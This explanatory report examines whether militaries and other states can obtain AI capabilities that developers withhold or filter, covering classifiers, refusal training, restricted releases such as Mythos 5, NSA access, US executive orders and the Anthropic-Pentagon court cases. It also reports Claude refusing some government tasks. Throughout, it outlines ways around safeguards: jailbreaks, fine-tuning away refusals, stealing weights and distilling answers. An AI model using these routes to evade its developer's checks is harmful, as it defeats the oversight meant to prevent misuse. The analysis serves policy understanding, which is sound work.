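# Can militaries and other states obtain AI capabilities that developers withhold or filter for safety?

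## What does it mean to withhold or filter an AI capability?

Some developers of large AI models keep some of their models' capabilities from the public because they fear someone will use them to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A *withheld capability* is one that a model has but that its developer offers to nobody, or only to chosen users. A *filtered capability* is one that the developer blocks with safeguards in a released model, or kept the model from learning by leaving material out of its training data. Militaries, intelligence services and other state bodies have uses for such capabilities. Whether they can obtain them anyway, and use them for purposes the developer did not intend or forbids, depends partly on law and money and partly on where the developer has placed the technical barrier.

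A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program has the model predict each next word in enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines without the developer. They can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data and costs far less than the original training.

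The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI do not share the weights of their strongest models. Customers use those models through an app or an API, which sends their requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud provider and returns the answers. The developer can add any checks it chooses to this process. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer loses that control over the downloaded copies.

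### Five places to put a barrier

The earliest place to withhold a capability is the training data. A developer can remove texts on, say, the enhancement of pathogens before training starts, so that the model never learns the material. The resulting gap is in the weights, so it is the same for a customer, a thief and someone who downloads the model, though anyone who holds the weights can still try to fill it by fine-tuning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists deduplication and classification among the company's methods for cleaning data, without linking either to safety. The biology test results leave little doubt that a great deal of sensitive knowledge remained in the training data.

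After the model has learned from text, the developer trains it to act as an assistant, which includes refusal training, or teaching it to decline harmful requests. Refusals are also stored in the weights, so copies of the weights include them, but refusal training does not remove the model's underlying knowledge. Anthropic relies on this in its testing. For red-teaming and several trials with human participants, it used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the training against harmful answers. It expected that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the finished model's, though it did not compare the two directly. A customer who has only the API cannot retrain the model and must look for a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak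 tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Classifiers are separate programs that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them. It also does not include the slower checks that developers make after an exchange, such as reviewing logs for signs of abuse and closing the accounts involved.

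A developer can also check users' identities and give some accounts more access than others. The account list is on the server, but it can control behavior trained into the weights. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to shift its refusal boundary, so that it refuses a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk.

The last option is not to release the model at all. Outsiders then have no service to manipulate, but the developer still stores the weights, sometimes in a version with fewer safeguards than any it sells. For example, Anthropic's staff and invited testers used a helpful-only model that the company does not offer as a product.

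A state that uses a model through the API faces all of these barriers, but one that has the weights faces only the safeguards trained into the model, and it can work on removing them for as long as it likes without being monitored.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

The clearest example is Anthropic's release of one model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both have the same weights. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with additional safeguards. It released Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners that defend important software and infrastructure. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic planned to deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

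Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 mostly in a set of classifiers. Anthropic says these trigger on requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and building frontier AI models, and on attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. In the apps, a flagged request passes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice naming the model that handled it. The main API blocks the request by default and gives a reason, but software developers can choose to have the weaker model answer instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, and about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects that don't trigger the classifiers.

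Anthropic's decision to sell the model widely depended on these filters. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic says its tests showed that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company was judging its own product, but the testers included outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

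Developers can easily change filters that run on their servers, and users can find them hard to detect. At launch, Anthropic had a different safeguard for requests about building frontier AI, which would make the model less effective without telling the user, by altering prompts among other methods. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that after an angry reaction, the company replaced this within 48 hours with the visible switch to Opus 4.8. A government that uses such a model through the API cannot be sure it is getting the full capability it was promised.

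Anyone who copied the weights of Fable 5 would also have those of Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are now making this a priority. In September the company released a successor in the same two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes in their *System Card* (2026).

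### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a somewhat different way. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra had met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, where it sets its own safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, all with no human help. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

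Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to the public. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for security and writes patches but refuses to produce a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that a flaw can be used in an attack. OpenAI first opened the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

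OpenAI builds more of the barrier into the model itself than Anthropic seems to with Fable 5. It combines trained refusals with classifiers and later review, and it attributes Astra's improved resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques. A stolen copy of Astra would therefore keep the safeguards trained into it, though these may offer little protection against someone able to fine-tune the model.

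The company went further in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced a separate model for finding and fixing security flaws. The model went first to a limited number of customers in a more restricted programme, Daybreak Red. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying other outlets, quotes OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". If that is right, even a perfect jailbreak of Astra would not match what Daybreak Red customers have, because the extra skill is in the weights of a model that the public service doesn't use. The next general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had tighter default limits than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded it was less useful even for permitted security work.

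### How much lies behind the barrier

The best public measurements come from AISI, which built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

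A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could be partly luck, but the later version was also the first model to get through a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

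Nobody was defending these networks, and the models started with a foothold inside and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. It then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

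Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats from AISI that weaken the result: no security team was watching the network, an important Windows protection was off, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to reach. The result still matters here because AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so it measured the capabilities a state would have if it got past those safeguards. OpenAI sells both models to the public with the safeguards on.

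Some sceptics doubt that the abilities are so exceptional. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair point against the more dramatic claims, but the lack of a catastrophe could mean either that the ability is less dangerous than Anthropic suggested or that OpenAI's safeguards worked.

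In biology the evidence is thinner, and more of it comes from the developer. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, three generalist biologists and three plant-disease specialists each worked with a specialist in language models, and each team had 16 hours to design a defence of rice crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three plant-disease specialists' teams, though six teams is a very small sample. Anthropic still concluded that the model without safeguards can significantly help "well-resourced threat actors", a category that would include state weapons programmes.

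### Holding back for other reasons

Developers also withhold information for reasons that have little to do with safety. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Mythos 5's size, architecture, training data or training methods. This is ordinary commercial secrecy, and customers lose no functions because of it, but a state that wants to build its own model has less to copy.

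A ban by country restricts who can use a model but doesn't change the model. The developer or its government blocks access for people in a certain country or companies with owners there, while the same product is still sold elsewhere. Someone who gets around the ban with a foreign account gets the public version, including its filters.

Under a contract limit, the customer promises not to use the model for some purpose, such as choosing targets for weapons, even though the model may be able to do it. Unless the developer adds a technical check, it relies on the customer's word and on whatever it can observe. A developer can later add a filter to enforce the same limit. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and with Fable 5 the company added a classifier to enforce the ban, so as not to help "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

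### Three kinds of state and six routes

A barrier's effect on a government depends on that government's relationship to the developer. The developer's own state can buy and negotiate like any large customer, but it can also pass laws and give orders. For example, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored them.

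A state allied with the developer's own has little power to compel the developer, but the developer may still choose to give it considerable access. AISI, part of the British government, has run American models with their cyber safeguards switched off, although for evaluation, not operations.

A rival state cannot expect the developer to offer it access and has no legal power to compel the company, so it must bypass the developer or do without the capability. Which government is the home government and which is a rival depends on where the developer is based. For a Chinese developer, the home government is China's, and the United States is a rival.

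Six routes could bring a withheld or filtered capability into a state's hands:

- **Agreement:** the developer gives the state access to a version that the public cannot have.
- **Pressure on the developer:** the state uses its laws, its contracts or its buying power to make the developer lift a limit.
- **Extraction through the service:** the state uses the API or app under false pretences, gets round the filters, or trains its own model on the answers.
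- **Theft:** the state copies the weights.
- **Open models:** the state downloads an open-weight model and adapts it.
- **Independent development:** the state, or a company under its control, trains a comparable model itself.

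## When do governments receive the withheld versions by agreement?

A developer that withholds a model from the public may still give it to governments. Anthropic supplied Mythos to a growing list of chosen organisations, and according to press reports American and British agencies had it within weeks. A state that gets a model this way doesn't need to break a filter or steal the model, but it depends on the developer's consent and terms.

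### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos, began in early April 2026, two months before Fable 5 went on sale. Its purpose was to let the owners of important software find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. It started with about 40 organisations, of which Anthropic had named 12, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the National Security Agency, or "roughly 50" according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200.

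Most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner must first meet Anthropic's security requirements. The announcement does not specify these requirements or what a partner may do with the flaws it finds. The first partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the time of the announcement.

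Anthropic also said it was not yet selling Mythos-level abilities openly because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Only a week later, it put Fable 5 on general sale with its new classifiers in place.

Giving more partners access to a model gives outsiders more ways to reach it. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that unauthorised users accessed Mythos through a third-party contractor.

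### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks for the US government, and helps protect the government's own systems. It belongs to the Defense Department, which had excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms. In April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway. Axios cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said other parts of the department were using it too. It could not establish what the NSA did with the model, though other organisations mostly scanned their own systems. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

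The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to a summary in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. Curry (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft systems for vulnerabilities, and then began to explore offensive uses.

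Some retellings of the report make stronger claims. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* says the agency is "apparently using it for offensive purposes". But TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* says it remains unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos in active campaigns or whether the engineers help with live hacking. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

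The fullest account is a New York Times article from August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials told the Times that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the military's defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One recently departed senior official said that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

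All three outlets relied on unnamed sources. But their accounts are consistent, and officials defended the arrangement to the Times instead of denying it, so the NSA very probably had the model and tested it for offensive use. The evidence that the NSA used it in live operations is much weaker, since none of the accounts describes a particular break-in.

The agency's importance also did not guarantee its access. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency's staff had lost access to the newer model because of a decision by their own government.

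Some agencies with a purely defensive job had to wait longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, did not have Mythos in April, although Anthropic had briefed it. The reason is unclear, but the administration had been cutting CISA's capacity. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes talks at the time about giving the model to other civilian agencies. For example, the Energy and Treasury departments could use it to find weak points in the electric grid and the financial system.

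### Testing with the filters off

Government testing institutes need models without filters to measure what the models could do for someone who got past the filters. If a filtered model refuses to attack a simulated network, the tester learns something about the filter but very little about what the model can do. This is why AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. Axios reported that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Mythos.

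Testing and intelligence operations can use the same model, so only the institution's mandate and its agreement with the developer keep the two separate. A tester runs the model against a network built for testing and reports how well it did, while an intelligence officer runs it against a real target and keeps whatever access it gains.

That line is easy to blur. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through AISI, which would mean that an intelligence service gets the model through a testing institute. In the American case, the work that officials call "experimental" includes searching for weaknesses in foreign networks. If a search succeeds, the agency knows a way into a real network.

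### Models made for government customers

Anthropic also makes versions of its ordinary models for governments. It announced Claude Gov in June 2025 for American national security agencies, and said these models refuse less when they work with classified information. An analyst who follows a foreign nerve-agent programme might need a summary of an intelligence report on it, which a commercial model might decline to write because a poisoner could ask about the same subject.

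An agency with such a model gets some capabilities that are filtered for everyone else, but not Mythos's additional cyber skill. Although the model refused fewer requests, its use was still restricted. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Pentagon officials complained that Anthropic had presented them with 25 pages of restrictions on its government model. Negotiation reduced these to two, on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

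Other developers also supply the Pentagon. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on its June memorandum says that in May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. A Pentagon official told the Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This shows that the Pentagon gets public products quickly, but not that Google gave it anything unavailable to the public.

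### The American arrangements of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

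A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. Roll Call (2026) adds that developers can work with the agencies to choose the trusted partners. The government can therefore get a participating developer's model before the vetted companies that defend important software do.

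The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and use, among other things, according to a passage quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. A developer could presumably ask that officials only test the model. But the NSA is central to the scheme, and few agencies have more operational use for a model that is good at breaking into networks.

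The order contains no licensing requirement, and developers are free to stay out, though that may have become harder over the summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in August the administration called in executives from the largest developers and told them that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to build biological weapons or break into classified systems. The review exempted open models, which one executive thought made no sense because they can be just as dangerous.

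Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It does not require developers to hand over unreleased models or switch off their filters. It also orders the agencies to update their purchasing within 120 days and close the "capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce, many of whom apparently still had weaker tools than an ordinary subscriber.

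The memorandum's rules on control may affect filters more. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system on which their missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Read literally, the rule would keep classifiers that run on a developer's server out of important military systems unless the government had approved them. An agency could comply by running the model on its own network, or by having the developer promise not to change the filters without its permission.

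As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for purposes that include operational needs and "test and evaluation arrangements", but must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. An exception would let an agency keep a useful model from a company that the government is otherwise trying to exclude. The NSA seems to have had one already. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says that the Pentagon's ban did not apply to the NSA's supply of Mythos.

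The memorandum forbids the agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts this among the signs that the administration has become more careful. EPIC (2026), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, instead accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare has a point about the new testing requirements, but EPIC's reading is more convincing on surveillance. A ban on unlawful surveillance still lets an agency do whatever the law already allowed, and under its final section the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

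### Allied governments

Britain has the best-documented access of any ally, through AISI. Glasswing expanded to more countries in June. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the new members include NATO, and The Free Press Journal lists India among the countries included. Curry mentions European governments and banks. Anthropic's announcement presents these members as defenders of important software, and they must meet the same security requirements as everyone else in the programme. Their membership does not show that any of their armed forces or intelligence agencies have used Mythos against a foreign target.

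For Astra the evidence goes no further than AISI's tests.

Allies' access also depends on the U.S. government. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the June export-control directive cut off foreign citizens from Anthropic's model, including some of the engineers who had developed it, and that the government lifted the directive two weeks later without a public explanation. An allied government that relied on the model would have had no say in either decision.

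### Can defensive access be kept apart from offensive use?

Project Glasswing is based on the assumption that a developer can give out a model for defence without also equipping attackers. This is difficult because defence and attack begin with the same work. The model reads a program and finds, for instance, that a very long input will overwrite memory it should not touch. It then writes a short test to confirm the fault. A defender then writes a patch, while an attacker turns the test into a working exploit and uses it on someone else's machine.

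A filter can separate some of the later steps, as the one on the public version of Astra does. But Anthropic lists penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weaknesses, among the defensive uses of Mythos. A penetration tester needs the model to do most of what a real attacker would ask of it. Whether the work is legitimate depends on whether the network's owner has agreed to the test, and the model may have no reliable way to check. Anthropic says that making safeguards strong and precise enough is a "major challenge" because cybersecurity has both helpful and destructive uses.

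Choosing the customer should work better, at least for customers that only defend. A water company has its own systems to fix and little reason to attack anyone else's. The NSA both defends and attacks. When it finds a flaw in a Microsoft product, the same flaw probably exists on computers in Beijing as well as in Washington, so the agency has a reason to keep quiet about it. Under a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US officials decide whether to tell the manufacturer by weighing the flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it open. The model's developer has no part in that decision.

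Even an agency that reports every flaw has some time to exploit it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the many flaws that models like Mythos can find. Until users install a patch, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to attack them.

Encryption raised a similar problem in December 2026. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that after new discoveries by AI companies, the NSA urged agencies to upgrade the systems that protect national security information. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Still, defenders can use a method for breaking encryption to learn what to replace, while spies can use it to learn which messages might become readable. CBS notes that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere collect encrypted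 data they cannot yet read, hoping to decrypt it later.

Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* reports that a source close to Anthropic defended the overlap to the Financial Times, arguing that stronger defence requires offensive capabilities because America's adversaries could build similar tools. This is a good argument for letting the NSA attack its own networks with Mythos, because otherwise it cannot know how they would stand up to a rival with a comparable model. It is a weaker argument for breaking into Iranian networks, which has to be justified separately by the value of the intelligence or the military advantage.

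Anthropic may not have tried to keep defensive and offensive uses apart. Neither of the limits it insisted on in its dispute with the Pentagon concerns hacking foreign governments, and The Decoder thinks the company probably sees no conflict between such hacking and its values. If the Financial Times is right about the engineers, Anthropic's own staff were there to help the NSA, so the agency did not have to turn a defensive tool to offence without Anthropic's knowledge.

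## Can a developer's contract limits hold against its own government?

Anthropic was reportedly willing to help the NSA break into foreign networks, but it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain under two statutes. One federal court has struck down the exclusion under the first statute, and another has upheld it under the second. Anthropic has not had to give up either limit, but it has lost the Pentagon as an ordinary customer. Other developers have agreed to supply the department instead.

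### How a usage policy becomes a contract term

A developer's usage policy starts as one document for all its customers, and it binds those who sign an agreement that includes it. A large customer can negotiate its own version, as the Pentagon did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

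Anthropic supplied much of this work through other companies, which ran the platforms and accepted the policy. A Pentagon memorandum refers to the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor", meaning a company that contracts directly with the government and hires subcontractors. Under American procurement law, usually only the company that signed with the government can bring a contract claim against it. A developer working as a subcontractor has to take its complaint to the prime contractor, which may not want a dispute with its biggest customer.

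A developer that has its own contract with the government is not much better off. The courts and boards that hear federal contract claims mostly award money, and generally cannot order an agency to stop using a product. Damages would also be hard to calculate, since Anthropic might lose no revenue if an agency used Claude to compile files on Americans. Cutting off the service is risky too, because the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a supplier to keep working until the dispute is resolved. The government can usually end the contract whenever it likes.

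The developer also has to find out about the breach. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. It called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. A developer that ends service on such a network can only decline to supply the next model. The existing copy keeps working, so the refusal affects the military only once that copy falls behind competing models.

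### The dispute, from September 2025 to March 2026

The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. A dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The department insisted on a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

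Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in his emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, browsing histories and other scattered data, then have a model assemble them into a profile of each person. On weapons, he objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so serious.

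On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's demand general policy, ordering officials in an AI strategy memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the memorandum's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and a demand for models "free from usage policy constraints".

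An overseas military operation then worsened the disagreement. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. The California court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and no one disputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

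Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it understandably alarmed a military customer, who would not want to need a supplier's permission during a missile attack.

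Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Two days later Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

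President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

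### The California ruling

Hegseth had issued designations under two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a procurement law specific to the Defense Department, in the district court in California, together with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. It had to challenge the other, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That section is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers federal agencies generally.

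In March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that the appeals judges had not yet considered whether Hegseth acted lawfully. They acknowledged that Anthropic faced some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the government's control over AI procurement during an active military conflict.

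On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures and acted arbitrarily. The government, she found, had violated Anthropic's right to due process by imposing the measures without first giving it a hearing.

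She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Once a plaintiff shows that protected speech was a substantial reason for a punishment, the government must prove it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum supporting the designation. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

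The government's other dealings with Anthropic supported Lin's conclusion. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security, only days before calling it a danger to national security. After the designation, the government was discussing uses for Mythos with the company.

Lin's ruling lets a developer criticise the government without being banned from doing business with every defence contractor, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier.

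### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) had reported after the May hearing that both judges questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth.

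The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read as referring to hostile conduct, because the words around it all do.

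The majority gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in the company's petition and reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, even if the developer does it openly and for good reasons. Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

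The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive in the California court's sense. Katsas held that section 4713 requires no motive. But the judges disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The D.C. Circuit concluded that he excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

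The majority relied mainly on three pieces of evidence: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

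Some of this evidence looks weak beside the California findings. The refusals that the government mentioned most often were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. According to the firm, the majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. But Lin had found that a Claude model can't be updated like ordinary software. Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

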